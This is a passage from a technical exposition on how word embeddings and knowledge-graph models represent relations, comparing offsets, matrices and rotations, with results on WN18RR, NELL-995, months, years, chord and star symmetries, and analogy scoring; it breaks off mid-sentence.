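A car has an engine and a bus has seats, so "car is to engine as bus is to seats" is a reasonable analogy. But the context words that distinguish "engine" from "car" are different from those that distinguish "seats" from "bus", so no single offset should connect both pairs. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2021), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, use this example to show that offsets suit only some relations, and they derive the maps that the others need. They test these maps on knowledge graphs, which supply many example pairs for a relation, whereas an analogy supplies only one.

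### Knowledge graphs and link prediction

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (London, capital_of, UK). The subjects and objects are entities, which may be words, people or places. Most graphs have large gaps. *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (Balažević, 2021) cites a finding that 71% of the people in the Freebase knowledge graph had no recorded place of birth. Link prediction means inferring missing facts from the recorded ones.

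Most models for this task give each entity a vector and each relation a map. A score measures how close the map brings the subject's vector to the object's. Training raises the scores of recorded facts and lowers those of random triples, much as word2vec separates real word pairs from fake ones. The models learn the vectors only from the recorded facts, not from text.

Allen, Balažević and their colleagues assume that the same features of words, such as meaning and tense, determine both which words occur together and which words have a given relation. If so, the map that a relation needs between word vectors should also work well in a graph model.

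### Types of relation

The derivation starts from PMI vectors and treats each one as a list of features. For example, "milk" and "cheese" both occur with "dairy" and "breakfast". Any two words have a set of context words with which they co-occur to a similar degree. The words in that set define how the two are related, and the size of the set defines how strongly. Similarity is the extreme case, in which the set is the whole vocabulary.

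In a context shift, one word's surroundings differ from the other's in a fixed way. Going from "man" to "king" adds context, and Allen and colleagues call this a specialisation. Other shifts remove context, or both remove and add it. All pairs with the same shift have the same offset, as in the word-transformation account of analogies.

Many relations link one word to several others, so the added or removed context varies within a set, such as the contexts of different cities. If the set is small, the relation is close to an ordinary context shift. As the set becomes very large, the change is practically unrestricted, and the relation requires only that the two words be related.

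Allen and colleagues sort the relations of real graphs into three types, each a special case of the next.

| Type | Features of the two words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highly related | Shared features only | trim down, cut |
| Specialisation | Shared features, plus extra ones in one word | Leipzig, urban centre |
| Context shift | Shared features, plus extra ones in each word | aircraft, cabin |

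They conjecture that these types cover all semantic relations, because a relation must leave each feature unchanged, change it or ignore it. But this list does not specify how a feature changes. The relation between "hot" and "cold" reverses a feature, which no fixed offset can do. A projection that ignores the feature can show only that the two words are related, not that they are opposites.

### The map each type needs

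Suppose four words have the following three-dimensional vectors. The first coordinate stands for the theme of vehicles, the second is positive for wholes and negative for parts, and the third stands for everything else about the word.

| Word | Vehicles | Whole or part | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| engine | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| bus | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| seats | 3 | −1 | 5 |

The offset from "car" to "engine" is (0, −2, −6), and the offset from "bus" to "seats" is (0, −2, 6). Their cosine is −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions.

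A projection keeps part of a vector and discards the rest. To test whether two words are related through vehicles, we can keep only the first coordinate and compare what is left. All four words have the same value, 3, and "cheese" would have a value near zero. In general, a matrix P projects both vectors onto the subspace of shared features, and the comparison can use either distance or the inner product:

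|P w_x − P w_y|² = (w_x − w_y)ᵀ M (w_x − w_y)

(P w_x) · (P w_y) = w_xᵀ M w_y

where M = PᵀP. M is symmetric, so swapping the two words changes neither result. Addition cannot replace the projection, because moving every subject by the same amount leaves the differences in the other coordinates in place. The exception is similarity, where the two vectors already agree in every coordinate and the offset is zero.

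Specialisations and context shifts need an offset as well. P now also keeps the features specific to the relation's subjects, v_s, and those specific to its objects, v_o. The offset is r = v_o − v_s, and the condition is

P w_x + r ≈ P w_y

In the example, P keeps the first two coordinates and r is (0, −2). Adding r moves "car" from (3, 1) to (3, −1), which matches both "engine" and "seats". It would also match "handlebars", which are part of a vehicle but not of a car. Allen and colleagues point out that satisfying the condition is necessary but not sufficient for words to be related.

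Multiplying out the squared distance shows what the offset contributes:

−|P w_x + r − P w_y|² = −|P w_x − P w_y|² + 2r · (P w_y − P w_x) − |r|²

The first term on the right measures relatedness. The second is large when the object has features typical of the relation's objects and the subject has features typical of its subjects. Only this second term changes when we swap the two words, so the offset determines the relation's direction in this score. The score is 0 for "car" having the part "engine" and −16 for the reverse.

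### Where a single offset fails

If adding the offset u took "car" to both "engine" and "seats", those two words would need the same vector. Likewise, if one offset took both Leipzig and Helsinki to "urban centre", the two cities would need the same vector. When a subject has several objects with different vectors, the mean squared error is lowest when w_x + u lies at their average. The error that remains is the spread of the objects around that average, and no choice of u can reduce it.

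Multiplying by a matrix before adding the offset, as in the map A w_x + u, solves only half of this problem. The matrix A can send Leipzig and Helsinki to the same point, but the map still sends "car" to only one point. A model can match several objects exactly only if it also projects the objects' vectors or compares by inner product, since many different vectors can have the same inner product with a given vector. In practice the failure is gradual, because a link prediction test only requires the true objects to lie nearer than most other entities.

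A symmetric relation, such as the earlier example of opposites, must have an offset of zero. Balažević shows that a relation and its inverse, such as capital_of and has_capital, need the same projection and opposite offsets, and a symmetric relation is its own inverse. Least squares also gives a zero offset if the graph records each pair in both directions, because the differences w_y − w_x and w_x − w_y cancel in the average. A model with only an offset then ranks objects purely by how close they are to the subject, so it ranks the subject itself first.

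### Four graph models

Allen and colleagues compare four link prediction models whose maps differ in their use of matrices and offsets. In each model, w_x and w_y are the vectors of the subject and the object.

| Model | Score | Form of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | Minus the squared distance from w_x + r to w_y | Offset |
| DistMult | w_xᵀ R w_y, with R diagonal | Stretch of each axis |
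| TuckER | w_xᵀ R w_y, with R a full matrix | Matrix |
| MuRE | Minus the squared distance from R w_x + r to w_y, plus b_x + b_y, with R diagonal | Stretch and offset |

A diagonal matrix is symmetric, so DistMult gives the same score to a fact and its reverse. TuckER's matrices don't have to be symmetric. Each is a weighted sum of prototype matrices that all relations share, which helps with relations that have few recorded facts. MuRE adds a constant for each entity, b_x or b_y, which lets some entities be more likely to be subjects or objects in general.

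MuRE comes closest to the map derived for context shifts, but it transforms the subject's vector and leaves the object's unchanged. In the example with vehicles, if R removes the third coordinate and r is (0, −2, 0), MuRE moves "car" to (3, −1, 0), which is 4 units from "engine" and 5 from "seats". Projecting both sides would make both distances zero.

MuRE resembles the theory because, as Allen explains in his thesis, the same researchers developed the two together and used early insights from the theory in the model. MuRE's good results therefore show that the theory led to a useful design, but they are weaker evidence for the theory than the success of an independently designed model would be.

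The comparison includes a fifth model, a version of MuRE in which R leaves every vector unchanged, so it has an offset and the entity constants but no stretch. Allen and colleagues added it because TransE's scores do not convert sensibly into probabilities. A TransE score is minus a squared distance, so it is never positive and its sigmoid never exceeds 0.5.

### Ranking results

The first test uses WN18RR, a graph of 40,943 entities and 11 relations from WordNet. The second uses NELL-995, which has 75,492 entities and 200 relations. Allen and colleagues classified a random sample of 12 of those relations. They left out FB15k-237, another commonly used graph, because nearly all its relations are context shifts. All the models have 200-dimensional entity vectors and the same training settings.

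For each test fact, the object was replaced with every entity in the graph and the resulting triples were ranked by score, then the same was done for the subject. Hits@10 is the share of these rankings with the true fact in the top ten. The table gives the results for six WN18RR relations and for each graph as a whole. In WN18RR, verb_group links verbs with similar meanings, also_see links loosely similar words, and hypernym links a word to a more general one. Instance_hypernym does the same for named things such as Leipzig, and domain_topic links a word to its field, such as "quark" to "physics".

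| Relation | Type | TransE | MuRE, offset only | DistMult | TuckER | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb_group | Related | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| also_see | Related | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| instance_hypernym | Specialisation | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| hypernym | Specialisation | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| domain_topic | Context shift | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
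| has_part | Context shift | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| All of WN18RR | | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| All of NELL-995 | | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The theory predicts that relations between highly related words will be the easiest for every model and will need only a matrix, while specialisations and context shifts will need both a matrix and an offset. The first prediction holds clearly on WN18RR. MuRE scores best or joint best on all ten of that dataset's relations, and on seven of the nine specialisations and context shifts from NELL-995.

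Most of MuRE's overall gain over its offset-only version on WN18RR comes from one relation, hypernym. Hypernym makes up 40% of the test facts, and MuRE's gain of 0.08 on it accounts for roughly two thirds of the overall gain of 0.05. The gain is only 0.04 on has_part and 0.02 on instance_hypernym.

Comparing the offset-only model with DistMult, which uses only a matrix, gives mixed results. DistMult should do better on relations between highly related words. It does so on all three such relations in NELL-995, by 0.06 to 0.08, but on WN18RR it is only slightly ahead on verb_group and well behind on also_see. For the other types of relation, the offset-only model has a small advantage on most of those in WN18RR, while DistMult does better on six of the nine in NELL-995. Results for part-whole relations also differ, with the offset-only model ahead by 0.03 on has_part in WN18RR and DistMult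 ahead by 0.16 on NELL-995's relation between body parts.

TransE's low scores are weak evidence about how well offsets represent relations. The offset-only version of MuRE represents relations in the same way, yet it scores 0.52 on WN18RR where TransE scores 0.38, and 0.31 on has_part where TransE scores 0.04. The gap must come from the entity constants and the way they affect training. Other researchers have also obtained much higher scores with TransE itself. *BiQUE* (Guo and Kok, 2021) lists a Hits@10 of 0.501 for it on WN18RR. *SMART* (Amouzouvi, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.515 with only 32 dimensions, just below the 0.525 it lists for MuRE at that size.

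The gap between the two models is larger when the correct answer has to come first. In Amouzouvi and colleagues' comparison, TransE ranks it first in 27.4% of cases and MuRE in 42.1%. An offset alone therefore often gets close to the right entity without ranking it first, as we would expect if it doesn't remove irrelevant differences between words.

### True-or-false predictions

Allen and colleagues also tested whether the models could classify single facts. They counted a triple as predicted true if the sigmoid of its score exceeded 0.5, and measured what share of the known facts in the WN18RR test and validation sets met this threshold.

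| Relation | MuRE, offset only | DistMult | TuckER | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb_group | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| domain_topic | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| has_part | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| hypernym | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The models with only a matrix almost never recognise new facts about parts or general terms, which supports the claim that these relations need an offset. These results give much weaker support for adding a matrix to the offset, since the offset-only model scores within three percentage points of the full model overall and slightly higher on has_part.

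However, this measure covers only triples known to be true, so a model that labelled every triple true would score 100%. Allen and colleagues therefore checked samples of the unrecorded triples that each model predicted to be true. They estimate that about 31% of these predictions were correct for the offset-only model, compared with 73% for MuRE and 60% for TuckER. The stretch seems to help mainly by excluding false triples.

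Some of the offset-only model's errors are what we would expect from the algebra of symmetric relations. One WN18RR relation links words with a common derivation, in WordNet's broad sense of the term, such as "question" and "inquire". Allen and colleagues list ten unrecorded triples that the model scored as almost certain for this relation. All ten link a word to itself, such as "worship" to "worship". The relation's offset is near zero, so the word closest to the predicted point is the starting word.

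### The matrices and offsets that the models learned

The theory also predicts that highly related words need nearly symmetric matrices and short offsets. Allen and colleagues measured symmetry on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a matrix equals its own transpose.

| Measure on WN18RR | Highly related | Other types |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of TuckER's matrices | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
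| Offset length, TransE | 3.0 to 7.2 | 5.0 to 23.3 |
| Offset length, MuRE with offset only | 0.45 to 0.97 | 1.53 to 3.18 |
| Offset length, MuRE | 0.69 to 0.97 | 1.03 to 2.11 |

The symmetry scores clearly separate the types, as do the offset lengths in the offset-only model. In MuRE, the offset lengths separate the types only narrowly, and the offset for hypernym is barely longer than the one for also_see. In TransE, the ranges overlap, and the offset for has_part (6.4) is shorter than the one for also_see (7.2).

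The scaling factors in MuRE's matrices also fit the theory. A relation that depends on many shared features should shrink few axes, and the matrices for highly related words do keep the most axes near full size. The matrices for other relation types vary more.

We would expect these patterns from any model fitted to symmetric facts, whatever the origin of its vectors. If a relation holds in both directions, a good fit requires a nearly symmetric matrix or a short offset. The measurements therefore confirm the algebra, but they give little evidence that graph models and word embeddings have the same underlying structure.

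### Hierarchy as a rival explanation

Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the relation types also differ in other ways that could affect the results, most importantly in how hierarchical they are. They measure this with the Krackhardt score. Among all pairs of entities with a path of relation links from the first to the second, the score is the share with no path back. On WN18RR, it is between 0 and 0.24 for the highly related types and at least 0.99 for all the others. The results on this graph therefore cannot show whether relations are hard because of their type or because they form hierarchies.

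NELL-995 separates the two explanations somewhat better. Collaboration between people or companies is classed as highly related, but it has a hierarchy score of 0.51, and MuRE's Hits@10 on it is only 0.58. The relation between a profession and a broader profession is classed as a specialisation, but its hierarchy score is 0.38, and MuRE reaches 0.66. Across the 12 relations, MuRE's results have a correlation of about −0.81 with the hierarchy score and about −0.75 with type, if the three types are numbered 0, 1 and 2. This difference means little with so few relations, but type does not predict difficulty better than hierarchy does.

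Hierarchy affects all the models, so it cannot fully explain the differences between them. MuRE gains 0.10 over its offset-only version on domain_topic but 0.01 on the relation between a group and its members. Hierarchy doesn't directly explain this difference, because both relations have a hierarchy score close to 1. The typology doesn't explain it either, since it classifies both relations as context shifts.

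The test itself may also disadvantage relations with many objects. Allen and colleagues note that if an entity has more than ten true objects, some of them must fall outside the top ten. A correct prediction can then count as a failure. Removing known facts helps, but true facts missing from the graph stay in the ranking.

### The indirect link to word vectors

Allen and colleagues assigned the types by judgement and justified each choice with a brief description of the features involved. For has_part, they describe the subject as a collection of objects and the object as a part of it. They did not compute PMI vectors for the related words to check whether the vectors share the features that the type requires. Some choices could reasonably have been different. For example, an athlete and a sport may be in related industries, just as two collaborators may be, but they classify the relation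 between athlete and sport as a context shift.

The experiments also contain no word embeddings. The argument is that if a score function has the right form, word2vec's vectors would be one of many good solutions for the graph model. Allen stresses in his thesis that he does not expect graph models to learn PMI statistics. The results therefore show that certain forms of map suit certain relations in vectors trained for that purpose, but not that a matrix fitted to existing word vectors would work equally well.

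Many WN18RR entities are also single senses of words. For example, the thirty-fifth sense of the verb "cut" has its own vector in the graph models. A static word embedding combines all the senses of "cut" in one vector, so a relation that holds for one sense may be much harder to recover. Allen also acknowledges that the theory ignores word order and that he has not checked what the offsets and shared subspaces represent.

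### Later evidence on the choice of map

Later comparisons suggest that overall scores on WN18RR don't distinguish well between maps. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020) compares many combinations of models, loss functions and training methods, and finds that several produce competitive Hits@10 scores on this graph. Even a model with no representation of relations performs about as well as some others. A large share of the facts link words that are close in meaning, so the proximity of their embeddings alone can place many correct answers in the top ten.

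Guo and Kok built their model, BiQUE, on the finding that relations need both addition and multiplication. BiQUE adds an offset to the subject's vector, then multiplies the result by a matrix that rotates and scales it. Removing the offset lowered the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer only slightly, from 0.504 to 0.490 on WN18RR and from 0.365 to 0.362 on FB15k-237, so the matrix can largely compensate for a missing offset.

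Guo and Kok also report results for QuatE², a model that represents relations only by rotations. Its Hits@10 is within 0.02 of MuRE's on seven of the ten WN18RR relations that Allen and colleagues tested. These include hypernym (0.283 compared with 0.28) and has_part (0.337 compared with 0.35), both of which should need an offset according to the theory. The two sets of results come from different training procedures, so small differences mean little. A rotation matrix need not be symmetric, so it can express direction without an offset. Allen and colleagues suggested that TuckER's asymmetric matrices might partly compensate for its lack of an offset, and QuatE²'s results suggest that the compensation can be almost complete.

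Balažević points out that the theory does not specify which kind of matrix a relation needs. MuRE and DistMult stretch the axes, while other models rotate the vectors. SMART, a model by Amouzouvi and colleagues, learns which of four transformations suits each relation: an offset, a rotation, a reflection or a scaling. On WN18RR, it almost always assigned reflections to verb_group and also_see. Reflections suit these relations because they are symmetric and a reflection is its own inverse. It always assigned rotations to hypernym and has_part. It usually assigned a reflection to instance_hypernym, which does not fit because that relation is asymmetric. For example, Leipzig is an instance of an urban centre, but the reverse is not true.

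SMART never selected an offset for any WN18RR relation, but this is not good evidence against offsets. Amouzouvi and colleagues attribute the result to the design of their framework. SMART also almost never selected offsets on a graph of company ownership, although TransE, which uses only offsets, had a slightly higher mean reciprocal rank than SMART there at 32 dimensions (0.552 versus 0.542).

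## Relations between months, years and other ordered words

Months differ in their position within a cycle, and years in their position along a line, so no binary attribute like gender or royalty turns March into April. Karkada and colleagues (2026) replace binary attributes with such positions and derive where the word vectors should lie.

### Why the months form a circle

Their main assumption is that how often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends only on the time between them. January and February then have the same value of M, the bounded substitute for PMI, as July and August or December and January. Let C(t) be the value for a gap of t months. In the 12 × 12 table of these values, each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. If the embedding has enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the inner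 products between the month vectors equal the entries of this table.

The eigenvectors of such a table are the same whatever numbers it contains. Number the months from 0 to 11 and give month m the entry cos(30°km), a wave that rises and falls k times a year. Multiplying row m of the table by this wave gives

Σ C(t) cos(30°k(m + t)) = cos(30°km) × Σ C(t) cos(30°kt)

where both sums run over the 12 possible shifts t. The sine terms cancel because a gap of t months forwards has the same value as a gap of t months backwards. The result is the original wave times a number that does not depend on m, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number is its eigenvalue, λ_k. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue.

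Scaling each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives Proposition 1 of the paper. After we subtract the average of the month vectors, month m has the coordinates

√(λ_k/6) cos(30°km) and √(λ_k/6) sin(30°km)

for k = 1 to 5, and one more coordinate that alternates between √(λ_6/12) and −√(λ_6/12). Each pair of coordinates places the months on a circle of radius √(λ_k/6). On the first circle, they stand in calendar order, 30 degrees apart. On the second, they are 60 degrees apart and go round twice a year.

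The radii depend on how quickly the association fades. Karkada and colleagues find that an exponential curve fits well, so each extra month multiplies the association by a constant q. "January" near "April" may mean the January before or the January after, so they add up the contributions from every route round the calendar. Apart from a common scale, this gives

λ_k = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(30°k) + q²)

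For a cycle with many small steps, the radius of circle k is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²k²). Here σ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of e (about 2.7), measured in half-cycles. The first circle is always the largest, and the slower the association fades, the more it dominates. With q = 0.5, the formula for twelve months gives these values:

| k | Turn per month | Eigenvalue | Radius | Length of a one-month step |
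|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 1.95 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 90° | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 120° | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 150° | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The smaller circles add ripples to the main one. In a plot of the three strongest coordinates, the third coordinate rises and falls twice over the twelve months, which bends the circle into the shape of a saddle's rim.

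### "Next month" as a rotation

We can derive the relations between the months from the positions given by the proposition. "Next month" cannot be the same offset for every month. Twelve steps lead from January back to January, so if each step added the same vector u, then 12u, and therefore u, would be zero. The earlier argument about "hot" and "cold" applies the same reasoning to a cycle of two.

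On the first circle, the offsets from January to February and from July to August are exactly opposite, because half a year is half a turn. On the second circle, half a year is a full turn, so the two offsets are identical. They are opposite for every odd k and identical for every even k. With q = 0.5 and all the coordinates included, the odd and even contributions to the inner product nearly cancel, so the cosine between the offsets is −0.02.

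Vector arithmetic can therefore give wrong answers. To answer "January is to February as July is to what?", we look for the month with the highest inner product with February − January + July. June's inner product exceeds August's by C(4) − C(6), which is positive whenever the association weakens with distance, so June ranks above August, the correct answer. Averaging over more example pairs doesn't help, since the twelve offsets between consecutive months average to zero.

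A single rotation, however, takes every month to the next. It turns the first circle by 30 degrees, the second by 60 degrees and so on, and reverses the sign of the alternating coordinate (strictly, this last step is a reflection). Applying it twice gives the month after next, and applying it twelve times returns every month to its starting point. We can show that such a map exists without finding the eigenvectors, because moving every month forward by one leaves all the inner products unchanged, and two sets of vectors with the same inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection.

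*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measured these angles in embeddings built from text8. The median turn per month was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 degrees on the second, close to the predicted 30 and 60. The eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. Perfect symmetry would make the two values in each pair equal, so the symmetry is only approximate in this small corpus.

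Word embeddings can encode some relations as rotations and others as offsets. Karkada and colleagues also analyse a vocabulary in which each word has a time of year and a list of binary attributes, all of which affect co-occurrence independently. The PMI is then the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part, which occupy separate coordinates. Changing an attribute adds an offset in the attribute coordinates, while moving through the year rotates the seasonal ones.

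### Years and other open sequences

Years do not wrap round, so the rows of their table are cut off at the ends and pure waves with a whole number of cycles are no longer eigenvectors. Let x run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, and let the association between two years be e^(−distance/σ). Karkada and colleagues prove that, when the years are closely spaced, the coordinates are still waves:

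- Odd-numbered coordinates are proportional to a_n sin(k_n x), where tan k_n = −σk_n.
- Even-numbered coordinates are proportional to a_n cos(k_n x) minus its average, where tan k_n = k_n/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k_n²).

In both cases, a_n = √(2σ/(1 + σ²k_n²)), so slower waves again have larger amplitudes. For example, when σ = 1, the first two values of k_n are 2.03 and 3.29. The first coordinate rises until x = 0.77 and then falls slightly, while the second is high in the middle and low near both ends. Plotted together, the two coordinates trace a horseshoe with its tips bent inwards.

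Statisticians knew this shape long before word embeddings. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) derives it for items spaced evenly along a line whose similarity fades exponentially with distance. Applying the result to 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005 produced two horseshoes, one for each party. A horseshoe of years is therefore evidence of an ordered sequence, but it shows little else about language. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) warns more generally that intuitive patterns in principal components, the main axes of variation in a dataset, can mislead.

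No rotation carries each year on the horseshoe to the next. Such a rotation would make all steps between consecutive years the same length, but with σ = 1 a step at the end is only about half as long as one in the middle. The rotation does exist before we drop the weaker coordinates, because the list of all years but the last has the same Gram matrix as the list of all years but the first. It sends the last year to a point that belongs to no year in the list. For the months, a rotation still carries each month to the next after we drop whole circles, because each circle has its own rotation.

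An offset for "next year" can work only approximately, and only over a short range of years. Near the middle of the horseshoe, successive steps are almost parallel. Steps at equal distances on either side of the middle have the same sine coordinates but opposite cosine coordinates. If the embedding keeps every coordinate, even neighbouring steps no longer point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity is −(1 − q)/2, where q is now the factor by which the association falls per year. Keeping only the first few coordinates therefore makes the relation look more like an offset than it is in the full table.

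### Reading a year from its vector

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, with weights fitted to predict some quantity. If a probe can recover the year, then each one-year step changes the weighted sum by about the same amount. The relation "next year" is then a shared offset once the vectors are projected onto one direction. Allen and colleagues derived the same form for context shifts.

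Karkada and colleagues explain why such a probe can work on a curved line of years. A sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and the slowest waves contribute most. For a sequence in one dimension, they prove that a probe using r coordinates has a squared error of at most about 12/(π²(r − 1)) of the variance. The proof assumes a cyclic sequence, but they tested the prediction on the years 1900 to 2020. They trained each probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the others, and repeated this 100 times for each r. The training error fell at roughly the predicted rate.

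With 11 coordinates, the bound allows an error of 12% of the variance, or about 12 years for a list of this length. The probe is then accurate enough to separate decades but not 1950 from 1951. More coordinates allow finer distinctions, but when r reached the number of training years, the probe fitted those years almost perfectly and the error on the other years rose to a sharp peak. Penalising large weights removed this peak.

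### Fit to text, embeddings and language models

The main corpus was English Wikipedia, with 2.72 billion words and a vocabulary of 25,000. In the table of months, M depended mostly on the gap between the two months, and an exponential curve fitted well except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. A constant error on the diagonal adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it changes the relative sizes of the circles but not the eigenvectors or their order. The values for years also fitted an exponential curve after Karkada and colleagues added a constant to remove negative values.

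The embeddings contained the predicted circle of months and open curve of years. The year curve had kinks at the two World Wars, which are discussed so often in Wikipedia that those years do not follow the general pattern. "May" was displaced from the circle because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when choosing the axes. They also treated dates such as "January 1" as single words and found the same kind of waves across all 365 days.

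Karkada and colleagues computed the embeddings from the eigenvectors of M, so the agreement between co-occurrence and embeddings is partly guaranteed. The symmetry of the real table is more informative. About half of that table's eigenvalues are negative, contrary to the simplest version of the theory, and these count as positive in the inner products between target vectors. Karkada and colleagues handle this by assuming that the positive and negative parts each have the symmetry. Their formula predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes well, but usually not their absolute sizes.

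The language model Gemma 2 2B provides a less direct test, because it learns by predicting text and computes its internal vectors from context. Months again formed a circle, and years an open curve. Given only a month name, the model also placed "May" off the circle, but the distortion faded over successive layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is". Some patterns came from how the model splits text. It splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues also compared vectors for the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings, Gemma and a text-embedding model. In all three, the strongest patterns varied gradually across the map.

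A model can represent the months in a circle without using that circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model has a circle of months, but it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's internal state into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered with the sum, sometimes with an extra 100.

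Waves in the vectors can also arise without any relation between the words. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of GloVe, FastText and many language models, and even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. They then trained a model on text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs. The waves remained, but a linear classifier could no longer predict a number's remainder after division by 10 from its vector. Researchers need checks like this before treating a wave as evidence of a relation.

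### Erasing the links between months

Karkada and colleagues erased the months' associations with each other, and the months' embeddings still formed a circle. In the table of counts, they set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance value, which makes all 144 month-to-month entries of M zero, although they describe the change as removing the sentences that mention two months. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months (again without "May") were in the right order on the circle, and their inner products closely matched the original associations, whereas an exact fit would have made those inner products zero.

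The explanation is that many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is p(i)[1 + g(t − t_i)], where g is positive near the favourite time and negative far from it. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is known, averaging over the year gives

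p(i, j) = p(i) p(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The symmetry that Proposition 1 assumed for months then follows for all seasonal words.

The circle then remains for the same reason that analogies remain when related pairs are deleted. Setting the 144 entries to zero can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24, while the eigenvalues for season grow with the number of seasonal words.

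In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues kept only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, erased the links between months, and still recovered the circle. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen" gave no clear order. They chose the seasonal words using the calendar order and each word's similarity to the month vectors, so the test with those words was likely to succeed. The test with the whole vocabulary is stronger evidence because it involved no such selection.

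### Chords, stars and other symmetries

Storan and colleagues extend the result from cycles to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of the words that leaves the table M unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. These rearrangements form a group, meaning that doing two in a row gives another symmetry and each can be undone. Storan and colleagues prove that the group determines the possible shapes of the coordinates and the text determines their sizes. The coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the rearrangements. For months, these give the sines and cosines. Each rearrangement preserves the inner products, so it acts on the vectors as a rotation or reflection.

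They tested a more complicated symmetry group on Bach's 371 chorales, treating the 24 major and minor chords as words. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion turns the intervals upside down, which exchanges major and minor. If both are symmetries, many entries of the table should be equal. Replacing each set of entries that should be equal with its average accounted for 82% of the variation in the table (an R² of 0.822), and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. Transposition alone reached 0.830 but needed 26 free parameters instead of 19, so adding inversion reduced the fit only slightly.

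The two strongest coordinates arrange the chords in the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. Moving up a semitone moves a chord 150 degrees around this circle. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours. The average cosine between the predicted and actual chord positions was 0.98 in this plane, and 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two planes.

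For stars, the symmetry is rotation of the sky. If two stars' co-occurrence depends only on the angle between them, the coordinates of their vectors should be spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere. The first three would give each star's position in the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the internal vectors of seven language models for 188 stars, constellations and similar objects, and found the expected order of harmonics in five models. The angle between objects accounted for 49% of the variation in inner products in Mistral Large 2, one of those five, but only 7% in GPT-OSS-120B.

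The evidence from text is weaker. In four astronomy books with 131,000 words, the predicted and actual positions of 39 objects had an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the objects were shuffled. But Storan and colleagues chose these four from 24 books because co-occurrence in them tracked the angles between stars. In text8, which is 130 times larger, the correlation was 0.01, partly because names such as "peacock" usually mean something else. Simulations suggest that matching the clarity of Mistral's pattern would take 32 to 64 times as much text of the right kind.

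Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many word families lack this symmetry, and that they chose months, chords and stars because these have it. Their theorems also cover only word embeddings, so applying them to language models depends on the observed resemblance between the two.

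## What analogy tests show about relation vectors

The evidence for shared offsets comes largely from analogy tests, such as Mikolov and colleagues' large set of questions. A model can answer analogy questions correctly without a shared offset, because the scoring procedure also gives high scores to words that are close to a word in the question.

### The scoring procedure

Take the question "man is to king as woman is to what?" and let a, a′ and b be the vectors of "man", "king" and "woman", each scaled to length one. The standard test computes the sum a′ − a + b, sets aside the three question words, and returns the remaining word with the highest cosine with the sum. The expected answer is "queen", whose vector we can call b′. For any candidate x, the cosine is

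cos(x, a′ − a + b) = (x · a′ − x · a + x · b) / |a′ − a + b|

The denominator is the same for every candidate, and the inner product of two vectors of length one is their cosine. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, conclude that the test returns the word with the highest value of

cos(x, a′) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b)

"Queen" therefore wins by being similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man".

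One large similarity can dominate this sum. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", both word2vec vectors and long vectors of positive PMI values gave the Iraqi city of Mosul instead of Iraq. The long vectors had these cosines:

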